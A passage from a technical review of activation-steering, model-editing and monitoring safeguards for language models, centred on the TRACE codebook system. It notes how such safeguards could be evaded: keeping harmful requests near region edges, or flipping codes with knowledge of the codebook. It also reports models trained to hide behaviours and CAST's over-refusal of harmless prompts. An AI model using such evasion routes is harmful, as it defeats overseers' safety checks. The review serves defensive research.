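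Correcting 1,392 false sentences in biographies written by a language model took 1,341 keys, because each corrected sentence was different and hardly any two could share a value. A table like this mostly lists individual exceptions rather than mapping activation space.

Hartvigsen and colleagues also tried replacing the hard lookup with soft attention over the stored entries. On question answering, this version scored 0.27 on the corrected questions and 0.25 on the original test. One weak result doesn't rule out soft lookups, but they may struggle with facts because a blend of "Paris" and "Rome" isn't an answer. Blending may be less of a problem when steering toward politeness, since half the usual push might still be useful.

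### What happens when someone rewords the question

A correction is of little use if it works only for the exact wording that produced the mistake. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested GRACE on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with questions such as "Which continent is Berkner Island in?" and a reworded version of each.

| Corrections made | Original wording | Reworded | Unrelated questions left unchanged |
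|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

The balls were evidently too small to include most rewordings. Splitting probably explains part of the decline, because every conflict between neighbouring corrections shrinks two balls.

*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) used a harder dataset in which the unrelated prompts closely resemble the corrected ones. After GRACE made 2,000 corrections to Llama 2, the model gave the new answer to every original prompt but to only 0.2% of the rewordings. Its answers to 99.7% of the unrelated prompts stayed the same.

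They blame what they call lexical bias, where activations can depend more on shared words than shared meaning. The activation for "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" is often closer to the one for "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to the one for "Pittsburgh is a twin city of". An edit applied throughout a ball large enough to include the rewording would then also change the answer about Portsmouth.

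To measure the bias, Rizwan and colleagues compared each prompt with one rewording and one lookalike. In the second layer, the lookalike was closer to the prompt in 46% of cases for T5-small (a 60-million-parameter model), 11% for Llama 2 and 10% for GPT2-XL. The figures were higher in the middle layers. But the 11% for Llama 2 is too low to explain its 99.8% failure rate on rewordings, so the small radius must have caused many of those failures. On T5-small and an easier set of questions, the same method succeeded on 99.3% of the rewordings but left only 73% of unrelated answers unchanged.

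They propose changing the space before drawing the balls. A small network learns to move rewordings closer to the original prompt and to push lookalikes at least a set distance away. Each correction then gets its own radius, equal to the distance to its farthest known rewording plus a small allowance. On Llama 2, this raised success on rewordings from 0.2% to 90.6% but lowered the share of unrelated prompts left unchanged from 99.7% to 86.9%. When they trained the network on one set of corrections and used it on another, success on rewordings was 81.8%, and 87.1% of unrelated prompts were left unchanged. Unlike GRACE, this method needs rewordings and lookalikes to train on.

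WISE stores its corrections in a copy of one of the model's weight matrices. It also has an on-off switch, but instead of measuring distance to a key, it uses the copy when the two matrices give sufficiently different outputs for an activation. Training makes this difference large for corrected questions and small for others. After 1,000 corrections, WISE scored 0.72 on rewordings and left its answers to unrelated questions unchanged, although it scored 0.77 on the original wordings, below GRACE's 0.93.

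*Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (Zhu, Wu and Shen, 2026) tested edits to medical models that answer questions about scans. Edits made with GRACE carried over to between 15% and 39% of reworded questions, depending on the model. Edits made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights, carried over to between 62% and 77%. But LoRA preserved only 3% to 11% of the model's correct answers to other questions about the same image, compared with 33% to 67% for GRACE.

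The best radius varied widely between models. The activations all pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of about 0.8 even between those from unrelated images and questions, but they were more tightly clustered in some models than in others. A radius that works well on one model can therefore include almost none of the activations on another, or almost all of them.

Zhu and colleagues also give two medical examples of an on-off switch failing. They used BalancEdit, a method related to GRACE that uses a rewording and a blank image to set each radius. One correction taught a model to recognize a single brain lesion, but it didn't switch on for an image of the same patient with a second lesion. Another corrected a diagnosis of consolidation (fluid or other material filling the air spaces of the lung). The patient's scan three months later was healthy, but the correction still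 switched on and the model reported consolidation again.

### Using a codebook to decide where to steer

Using the codes only to design the intervention also avoids jumps. *REAL* uses them to choose which attention heads to steer, then adds ordinary difference-of-means vectors to those heads at run time. It looks up no codes at that stage, so there are no region boundaries where the edit could jump.

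For each head, an encoder shortens the activation and cuts it into eight pieces, and each piece gets one of 32 codes. Training uses labels to pull truthful answers together and push untruthful ones away. Two small networks then learn which sequences of codes are typical of truthful and untruthful answers, respectively. The head's score is the AUROC for telling truthful from untruthful new answers by the ratio of the two networks' probabilities. The method steers the 48 highest-scoring heads, more strongly for those with higher scores.

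The main comparison is with ITI, an earlier method that chooses heads with linear probes. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, REAL's multiple-choice accuracy was on average a relative 20% higher than ITI's. The largest relative gain, 81.5%, came on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ITI had lowered accuracy from 40.2% to 24.5%. REAL reached 44.4%, about four percentage points above the unsteered model. The improvement was more convincing on Llama 2 7B, where accuracy was 26.9% with no steering, 32.9% with ITI and 39.3% with REAL.

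With 32 codes for each of the eight pieces, a head has about a trillion possible code sequences. When the researchers instead used a single code for the whole activation on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the codebook collapsed and they couldn't use it to steer.

### Many local edits against one global vector

Toxic comments include insults, threats and slurs, and their activations may lie in different regions. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) introduces CHaRS, a method that gives each region its own edit. CHaRS clusters the activations of toxic and harmless text separately, then pairs the clusters by optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the least total movement. For each toxic cluster, it computes the displacement from the cluster's centre to the average of the harmless centres paired with it. At run time, CHaRS blends these displacements,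 giving more weight to nearby clusters, so the edit doesn't jump at the boundaries between regions.

Makarov (2026) proved in *One Vector or Many?* that the pairing of toxic and harmless clusters can't change the average edit. Every pairing moves all the toxic data onto all the harmless data, so the average displacement, weighted by cluster size, is always the harmless mean minus the toxic mean. This is the ordinary global steering vector.

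Suppose activations are single numbers. Three quarters of the toxic ones are at 0 and a quarter at 4, so their mean is 1. Three quarters of the harmless ones are at 2 and a quarter at 10, so their mean is 4. Moving the large toxic cluster to the large harmless one, and the small toxic cluster to the small harmless one, gives displacements of 2 and 6, with a weighted average of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. Moving both toxic clusters to the overall harmless mean gives displacements of 4 and 0, which also have a weighted average of 3.

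Local edits differ from the global vector only to the extent that the program treats different activations differently. CHaRS hardly does this with its default settings for toxicity, because they use four clusters of whole-text averages and a single token's activation is about equally far from all four. The resulting edits averaged within 3% of the global vector. When Makarov ran the released code on two models with about 2 billion parameters each, CHaRS and global steering were statistically equivalent in all eight tests of toxicity and fluency. This casts doubt on the explanation for CHaRS's reported advantage in reducing toxicity, at least for models of this size.

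Makarov then built a version that does separate tokens, using 32 clusters of individual tokens and a much narrower blend. The table shows how much toxicity each version left at high steering strength, relative to a global vector fitted to the same kind of data.

| Steering method | Gemma-2-2B | Granite-3.1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| CHaRS default settings, 4 clusters | +2% | +1% |
| 4 clusters, narrow blend | −31% | −18% |
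| 32 clusters, narrow blend | −39% | −61% |
| 32 clusters, nearly the same edit for every token | −30% | −29% |

On 3,000 toxic prompts, using 32 clusters and a narrow blend reduced the number of continuations rated as probably toxic from 50 to 26 on Gemma and from 128 to 30 on Granite. At low strength, the difference was not significant. The text was somewhat less fluent than with the global vector at the same strength, but more fluent than with a global vector strong enough to remove as much toxicity.

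The version in the last row gives almost every token the same edit, yet it still beat the ordinary global vector by about 30%. Most of the benefit on Gemma could therefore come from finding a better global direction. Local edits may matter more on Granite, where the gap between the last two rows is 32 points. The advantage of the 32-cluster version also held under two other toxicity classifiers on Granite, but under only one of them on Gemma.

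Each toxic cluster also has to be paired with only a few harmless ones. When Makarov paired each with many at once, high-strength steering destroyed the text. A likely reason is that such edits all aim at nearly the same point, the mean of the harmless activations. At a strength of 3, an activation overshoots that point and ends up on the other side at twice its original distance, which reverses and doubles the differences between clusters.

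Rounding the model's weights to save memory did little harm to the local edits. Rounding to 4 bits moved the average edit by 11% to 13% of its length at CHaRS's blend width, about as much as it moved the global vector, and rounding to 8 bits moved it far less. With either rounding, the 32-cluster version still removed 88% to 92% of the toxicity. Edits fitted on the original model also worked on the 4-bit one, with no significant increase in toxicity. Blending presumably helped, since a small shift in an activation changes the blend weights only a little.

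### Moving activations toward a region's centre

A region can provide a point to move an activation towards, instead of a vector to add to it. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) describe activation space with a mixture of factor analysers in *From Directions to Regions*. Each region is a bell-shaped cloud with a centre μ and ten directions along which its activations mainly vary, and each activation has a probability of belonging to each cloud. They fitted 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

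The steering edit changes the activation x to (1 − α)x + αμ, which moves it a fraction α of the way to the centre μ. Two activations moved towards the same centre end up 1 − α times as far apart as they were. At α = 1, the edit replaces the activation with a code. If a table chose the centre by region, the edited activation would jump at a region boundary by α times the distance between the two regions' centres.

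Shafran and colleagues picked 250 centres at random rather than by lookup, steered the model toward each as it continued the words "I think that", and had another language model rate the results for fluency and for how well they matched the region's description. The centres beat sparse-autoencoder features and difference-of-means vectors in most settings. On Gemma, their median score was roughly double that of the autoencoder features. The methods didn't all aim at the same concepts, though, so some of the gap may reflect easier targets. Prompting the model and steering with directions trained on labels both did better than the centres, and increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 32,000 didn't consistently improve the results.

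In another experiment, they looked for the parts of Gemma's activations that determine a specific piece of information, and checked whether intervening on those parts changed the model's answers as intended. For a city's continent, language and country, the centres alone worked about as well as the centres plus local directions. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions. A table that stores only the region would therefore work poorly for steering that kind of detail.

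Some of the jumps may also be kept small, because neighbouring regions often share a theme. Shafran and colleagues compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours. In 61% of cases at least one neighbour had the same theme, and in 20% all three did. Similar edits would often make sense for neighbours that share a theme, but many edges would still separate unrelated themes.

### Letting the strength vary continuously

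Steering can depend on the activation without dividing activations into regions. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep one steering direction d per layer and compute its strength from the activation h. The edit is h ← h + (c · h + b)d, where d has length 1 and the weights c and the constant b are learned in training. Two activations a distance δ apart get edits that differ by at most ‖c‖δ, so the output doesn't jump at any boundary. The strength can also change sign. In one demonstration, the method made one field of a structured document more positive and another more negative in a single response.

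Hsu and colleagues learned c and b from only ten examples of the desired output per task. They tested 11 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, translation and refusing harmful requests, and left the task instructions out of the prompts. They compared their method, CLAS, with steering at a fixed strength and with DSAS, which multiplies a fixed strength by a probe's estimate of whether steering is needed. All three methods used the same directions. DSAS is a smooth version of the on-off gate in CAST, an earlier conditional steering method.

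| Steering strength | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 51.3% | 65.1% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Set by a probe (DSAS) | 49.0% | 67.7% | 75.4% | 76.6% |
| Learned from outputs (CLAS) | 58.9% | 86.5% | 83.6% | 88.0% |

A smooth gate alone barely helped. Hsu and colleagues point out that the probe learns to detect when steering is relevant, whereas CLAS learns whatever strengths produce the desired text. CLAS also sets the strength separately for each layer, so not all of its advantage comes from adapting to context. Choosing a lookup table's edits from its region labels is similar to using the probe, so a builder who does this might do better by tuning each edit on the text it produces.

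The benefit depended on the task. Averaged over the four models, CLAS raised accuracy from 42% to 76% on step-by-step reasoning and from 43% to 65% on translation. It scored 94.5% on refusing harmful requests, compared with 95% for a fixed strength, and did slightly worse on writing in a pompous style. For a safety table whose main edit is a push toward refusal, the larger question is probably when to apply the edit. The refusal test measured only whether the steered model refused.

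The timing and strength of an edit can matter more than its direction. On Qwen2.5 7B, CLAS reached 72.4% with a random direction, compared with 65.1% for a well-chosen direction at fixed strength. This didn't hold for the other three models, and random directions were much less reliable for detecting concepts.

CLAS can only move an activation along one line per layer, while a table can push cookery and poison-making prompts in unrelated directions. A builder could combine the two by keeping a separate edit for each region and reducing its strength to zero at the region's edge. In the four-code example, suppose each edit reaches full strength at a margin of 1. The prompt at (4.5, 2.8), with a margin of 0.2, gets a fifth of B's edit, and the reworded prompt at (4.5, 3.1), with a margin of 0.1, gets a tenth of D's. The edited activations are about 0.6 apart, compared with 3.3 at full strength,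 and the log still records a single row for each prompt. But a tenth of D's edit won't make the model refuse, so anyone who can keep a request for poison close to the region's edge will get an answer.

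## TRACE: one codebook for detecting, steering and keeping a record

TRACE uses a single codebook to detect harmful responses, steer the model away from them and record what it did. Garg and colleagues compared its detection and steering with continuous methods, and ran its detector with and without the codes. These tests are probably the most direct evidence so far on what region numbers add to a language model's safeguards.

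TRACE builds a separate table for each pairing of a model (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B or InternLM3-8B) with a set of labelled responses (WildGuard or S-Eval). The models' weights stay frozen.

### From an activation to a risk score and an edit

At each token of a response, TRACE reads the activation at one layer, passes it through a small encoder and finds the nearest of 800 codes. The codebook is trained similarly to that of CLVQ-VAE, the group's earlier system, but with an added penalty when harmful and safe responses share codes. The labels therefore help determine TRACE's regions, as they do a probe's decision boundary.

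Each code gets a harmfulness score. If N training responses contain the code and H of them are harmful, the program estimates the code's harmful share as p = (H + 10r)/(N + 10), where r is the harmful share of all training responses. The score is (p − r)/(1 − r) when p is at least r, and (p − r)/r otherwise. It runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 when p equals r.

About a third of the training responses for Qwen on WildGuard are harmful. A code that appears in 40 responses, 30 of them harmful, has p = 0.67 and a score of 0.5. A code that appears in 100 responses, 40 of them harmful, scores 0.09. TRACE treats any code with a positive score as harmful, including this second one, even though most of the responses containing it are safe.

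The detector is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one token to the next. At each token it takes in the activation, the region's average activation, the region's score and a measure of how common the region is, and it outputs a hazard q between 0 and 1. The running risk after t tokens is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₜ), which never decreases, and the program flags the response when this risk reaches 0.5. A hazard of only 0.001 at each of 700 tokens is enough for a flag. This accumulation may be one reason most false alarms on S-Eval come from the longest fifth of safe responses, although a detector that doesn't accumulate risk had the same problem.

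Steering uses only the code, not the detector. The program pairs each harmful region with the benign region whose average activation is closest, and subtracts the harmful average from the benign one to get a direction. When an activation lands in a harmful region, the program rotates it toward that region's direction without changing its length. It rotates the activation through a fraction of the angle between them, which is the strength setting times the code's score divided by the highest score in the table. The program leaves activations in benign regions unchanged.

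The edit can be very large. At the strength used for Qwen on WildGuard, 0.75, an activation in the highest-scoring region turns by 67.5 degrees if it starts at right angles to the region's direction. This moves it by 1.1 times its own length, while a nearly identical activation just across the edge in a benign region doesn't move.

### What the codes add to detection

Garg and colleagues trained the Qwen detector on only the activation, on only the information attached to the code, and on both. The table gives F1 scores. The whole-response score uses the judgement after the last token, and the streaming score counts a response as flagged if the risk crosses the threshold at any token.

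| Detector input | WildGuard, whole response | WildGuard, streaming | S-Eval, whole response | S-Eval, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation only | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.929 | 0.934 |
| Code only | 0.817 | 0.795 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Both | 0.835 | 0.837 | 0.933 | 0.935 |

Adding the codes to the activation changed F1 by at most 0.007, lowering it on WildGuard and raising it on S-Eval. Retraining the combined detector with different random seeds gave standard deviations of 0.004 to 0.011, so these differences could easily be noise. Garg and colleagues conclude that the codes are not the main source of the detector's accuracy.

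Using only the codes lowered the detector's F1 by only 0.013 to 0.049, even though a choice among 800 codes carries less than 10 bits per token and the raw activation contains 4,096 numbers. The recurrent network can combine hundreds of codes from one response, which makes up for much of the detail that each code loses.

The labels also helped a lot on WildGuard, where removing the penalty for sharing codes lowered the code-only detector's scores to 0.703 for whole responses and 0.686 in streaming. On S-Eval the scores barely changed, at 0.913 and 0.910. A codebook built without labels could therefore lose much more detection performance than the table suggests.

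The number of codes made little difference to the detector that uses both inputs:

| Test | 400 codes | 800 codes | 1,200 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, whole response | 0.820 | 0.835 | 0.827 |
| WildGuard, streaming | 0.820 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| S-Eval, whole response | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.939 |
| S-Eval, streaming | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.938 |

This is weak evidence about the best resolution, because the detector can always use the raw activation instead. Testing the three sizes with the code-only detector would be more informative.

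### Against a detector with no codebook

In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) attached a small recurrent network directly to a model's activations. Their results show how much memory and training can improve a continuous detector. For Qwen on WildGuard, a simple probe on the latest token had an F1 of 0.241 on whole responses and 0.498 in streaming. Adding memory raised these scores to 0.843 and 0.509. Training the network on the assumption that harmless text comes before harmful text then raised the streaming score to 0.833.

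Garg and colleagues retrained Kelp using the same layer as TRACE. The table compares the streaming F1 scores of TRACE and the retrained Kelp with those Li and colleagues published.

| Model and data | TRACE | Kelp, re-run | Kelp, published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, WildGuard | 0.837 | 0.803 | 0.833 |
| Qwen, S-Eval | 0.935 | 0.896 | 0.925 |
| Llama, WildGuard | 0.789 | 0.693 | 0.812 |
| Llama, S-Eval | 0.961 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
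| InternLM, WildGuard | 0.734 | 0.735 | 0.770 |
| InternLM, S-Eval | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.903 |

TRACE beat the re-run of Kelp in five of six settings, but it beat Kelp's published figures in only four, by at most about 0.015. Garg and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and note that Kelp's paper and code disagree on several details. A language model supplied the WildGuard labels, so TRACE's 0.004 lead on Qwen means very little.

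The codes can't explain TRACE's lead on Qwen, because the activation-only version of its detector also beat both sets of Kelp figures there. TRACE can also detect harmful responses later than Kelp. On InternLM and WildGuard, with both thresholds set to allow at most 5% false alarms on validation data, the two methods caught almost the same share of harmful responses, but Kelp's median detection came 3.7% of the way through the response and TRACE's came at 27.9%.

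### Steering against continuous methods

The closest continuous alternative for steering is conditional activation steering (CAST), described by Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. CAST is in effect a linear probe that switches on one fixed edit. It measures how well an activation aligns with a "condition vector" that represents, for example, harmful requests. If the alignment passes a threshold, CAST adds a refusal vector for the rest of the response.

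Garg and colleagues steered each model on prompts that had originally produced harmful responses, and used a classifier to measure the share of new responses that were harmful. On prompts that had originally produced safe responses, they counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". The table gives the harmful share, followed in brackets by the change in refusals in percentage points. Self-Reminder only adds prompt instructions telling the model to respond responsibly.

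| Model and data | No steering | TRACE | CAST | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, WildGuard | 0.873 | 0.306 (+0.6) | 0.278 (+24.1) | 0.289 (+7.6) |
| Qwen, S-Eval | 0.634 | 0.062 (−0.2) | 0.167 (+26.3) | 0.182 (+10.2) |
| Llama, WildGuard | 0.854 | 0.592 (+0.6) | 0.709 (+12.2) | 0.592 (+4.7) |
| Llama, S-Eval | 0.766 | 0.110 (+0.8) | 0.219 (+8.8) | 0.450 (−0.7) |
| InternLM, WildGuard | 0.841 | 0.435 (+0.1) | 0.297 (+23.1) | 0.561 (+0.8) |
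| InternLM, S-Eval | 0.795 | 0.249 (+1.2) | 0.353 (+34.3) | 0.522 (−8.9) |

For Qwen on WildGuard, refusals in the safe group rose from 24.8% to 25.4% with TRACE and from 24.9% to 49.0% with CAST. The test had 284 prompts in the harmful group and 1,441 in the safe group. CAST prevented about 8 more harmful outputs than TRACE but caused about 340 more refusals. Adding a single refusal direction to every activation eliminated harmful outputs, but the model then refused 96.5% of the safe group.

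TRACE wasn't always the most effective at preventing harm. CAST left fewer harmful outputs than TRACE on Qwen and InternLM with WildGuard. The written reminder did slightly better than TRACE on Qwen with WildGuard and equally well on Llama, where 59% of the outputs were still harmful.

Some of CAST's extra refusals may have been appropriate. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists about 945 harmless prompts in its test set of 1,725, so the safe group of 1,441 must contain nearly 500 harmful requests that Qwen had answered safely. Refusing those is reasonable. But CAST refused about 706 prompts in the group, so even if it refused every harmful request, it must have refused roughly 200 harmless ones.

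CAST is also a rather unreliable standard for comparison. In Lee and colleagues' tests on three models, it raised refusals of harmless prompts by only 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points. Those prompts were general instructions, whereas many of WildGuard's harmless prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that CAST treated most maths problems as harmful on Llama-3.1-8B. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports the opposite problem on Gemma 2 2B, where CAST's switch often stayed off and toxicity fell only a little.

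The comparison also gave TRACE an advantage in training data. Its codebooks were trained on each benchmark's training responses, while CAST used its own released data and one configuration per model. Besides the codebook, the methods differ in that TRACE decides again at every token and pushes toward a nearby benign region, while CAST decides once from the prompt and pushes toward refusal. Isolating the codebook's effect would require keeping TRACE's edits but using a probe's score to control them, and Garg and colleagues report no such test.

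### Damage to the text

A low harmful share can also mean that the model is writing nonsense. Garg and colleagues therefore set four limits for validation, which used 200 harmful and 200 safe responses per setting:

- On average, more than half of the three-word sequences in a response had to be distinct.
- The text could not become too improbable according to the unsteered model.
- The program could edit at most 90% of tokens on average.
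- At most 20 of the 200 safe responses could newly fail a basic quality check.

Three of the six final settings missed a limit. The distinct share was 0.39 for Llama on WildGuard and 0.48 for InternLM on S-Eval, and 26 safe responses newly failed the quality check for InternLM on WildGuard. Qwen on WildGuard passed narrowly, with a distinct share of 0.51 and 11 newly failed responses. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall in harmful outputs may come from degraded text.

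The refusal figures don't measure this damage, because garbled text usually doesn't contain "I cannot". Answers to many safe prompts could have got worse even though refusals rose by just 0.6 percentage points.

Varying the edit strength with each code's score meant fewer safe responses newly failed. When every harmful code on Qwen and WildGuard got a full-strength edit, the harmful share in validation fell from 0.410 to 0.170, but the number of newly failed safe responses rose from 10 to 30. On S-Eval, that number rose from 13 to 49.

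Even with graded edits, TRACE edited at least one token in 1,081 of the 1,441 safe responses for Qwen on WildGuard, with an average of 181 edits in each. The detector wrongly flagged only 65 of the safe responses. One likely reason is that any code with a positive score triggers an edit, however weak its link to harm. Also requiring the detector's risk to pass a low threshold would probably avoid many of these edits, but it could delay steering in harmful responses.

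### What a reviewer can learn from the record

TRACE logs each token's code and the running risk during detection, as well as the pair of codes behind each edit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability for AI agents as keeping decisions "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties", and links it to tamper-evident logs.

TRACE's steering log comes fairly close to this. The code alone determines whether an edit happens and which direction it uses, so a reviewer can check both against the table. The detector's decision is harder to reconstruct because the detector also uses the raw activation, which the log of codes doesn't include. A detector whose inputs depend only on the code numbers would fix this, but for Qwen on WildGuard it would lower streaming F1 from 0.837 to 0.795.

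A reviewer also needs to know what the codes mean. Garg and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read 25 excerpts for each code in the Qwen/WildGuard table and describe any pattern they shared. They repeated this three times with new samples and kept a name if at least two runs agreed. Of the 796 codes common enough to test, 422 got a consistent name. These codes account for 46.4% of the tokens in the test set.

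The next table shows the average share of each response's record that went to different kinds of code. Neutral and ambiguous codes make up the rest. For flagged responses, the record stops at the flag.

| Detector's decision | Responses | Codes labelled harmful | Codes labelled benign | Codes with no agreed name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alarm | 251 | 5.95% | 1.01% | 75.75% |
| False alarm | 65 | 4.95% | 1.31% | 76.34% |
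| Missed harm | 33 | 1.66% | 8.34% | 64.85% |
| Correctly passed | 1,376 | 0.23% | 26.60% | 41.65% |

Correct and false alarms have almost the same records. Three quarters of the record is unnamed, and the named part would barely help someone investigating a complaint about a blocked response tell whether the alarm was right. Flagged and correctly passed responses do have different records, but the detector's score already separates the two groups.

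The edit records are also sparse, with both codes named in only 7.9% of the 462,924 edits. Of the 283 harmful responses that TRACE edited, 79 had at least one edit from a code labelled harmful to one labelled benign. The most common edit of this kind went from a code for instructions on cyberattacks and data exploitation to a code for refusing requests for information.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a name is right, either. *DECODE* (2026) points out that when language models both write and judge descriptions of learned features, no outside reference exposes their mistakes. In TRACE, the same Gemini model names the codes and checks whether the names agree.

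Even accurate names might not help much. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked a language model to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. They gave it named sparse-autoencoder features and two other tools that describe activations. None of the tools made its predictions better than when it read the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never explained how one caused the other.

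In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with 56 models they had trained to hide unwanted behaviours. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Sparse-autoencoder features helped it little, but a tool that generated many varied prompts for the model to continue raised its success rate to 58.0%.

Neither study tested a codebook, and sparse-autoencoder features are a different kind of description. People did interpret the group's earlier codebook fairly consistently. In Garg and colleagues' word-cloud test of CLVQ-VAE, annotator agreement was 0.864 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.59 for ordinary clusters. But TRACE's evaluation does not test whether its record helps a person find the cause of a mistake. For now, the record is more useful for checking what the program did than for explaining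 why the model wrote something.

### Margins and deliberate attacks

Garg and colleagues don't measure how close activations are to region boundaries or test inputs designed to cross them. WildGuard includes jailbreaks, but none that target TRACE's codebook. The harmful share of 0.306 for Qwen therefore applies to existing attacks, and an adversary who knows the codes might do considerably better.

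Steering is probably more vulnerable to flips than detection, because the code alone determines whether an edit happens. The detector still has the raw activation after a flip, but the flip can also affect its output. For Qwen on WildGuard, the detector adds the region's score to the log-odds of each token's hazard. Moving from a region with a score of 0.5 to one with −0.5 divides the odds by 2.7 through this term alone.

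The effect of one flip on steering is hard to predict. TRACE assigns each token separately and made an average of 944 edits in each edited harmful response from Qwen, so a single missing edit may not matter. But one edit can change the next word, and all the text after it depends on that word. An adversary would probably need wording that keeps most of a harmful response in benign regions.

Garg and colleagues retrained the detectors with three random seeds but used only one codebook per setting, so the variation they report leaves out any effect of drawing the regions differently. Rumbelow's rebuilt dictionaries suggest that this effect could be substantial.

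Garg and colleagues' code and all three models are public, so other researchers could measure TRACE's margins and run the rewording search suggested earlier, using the activation-only detector for comparison.
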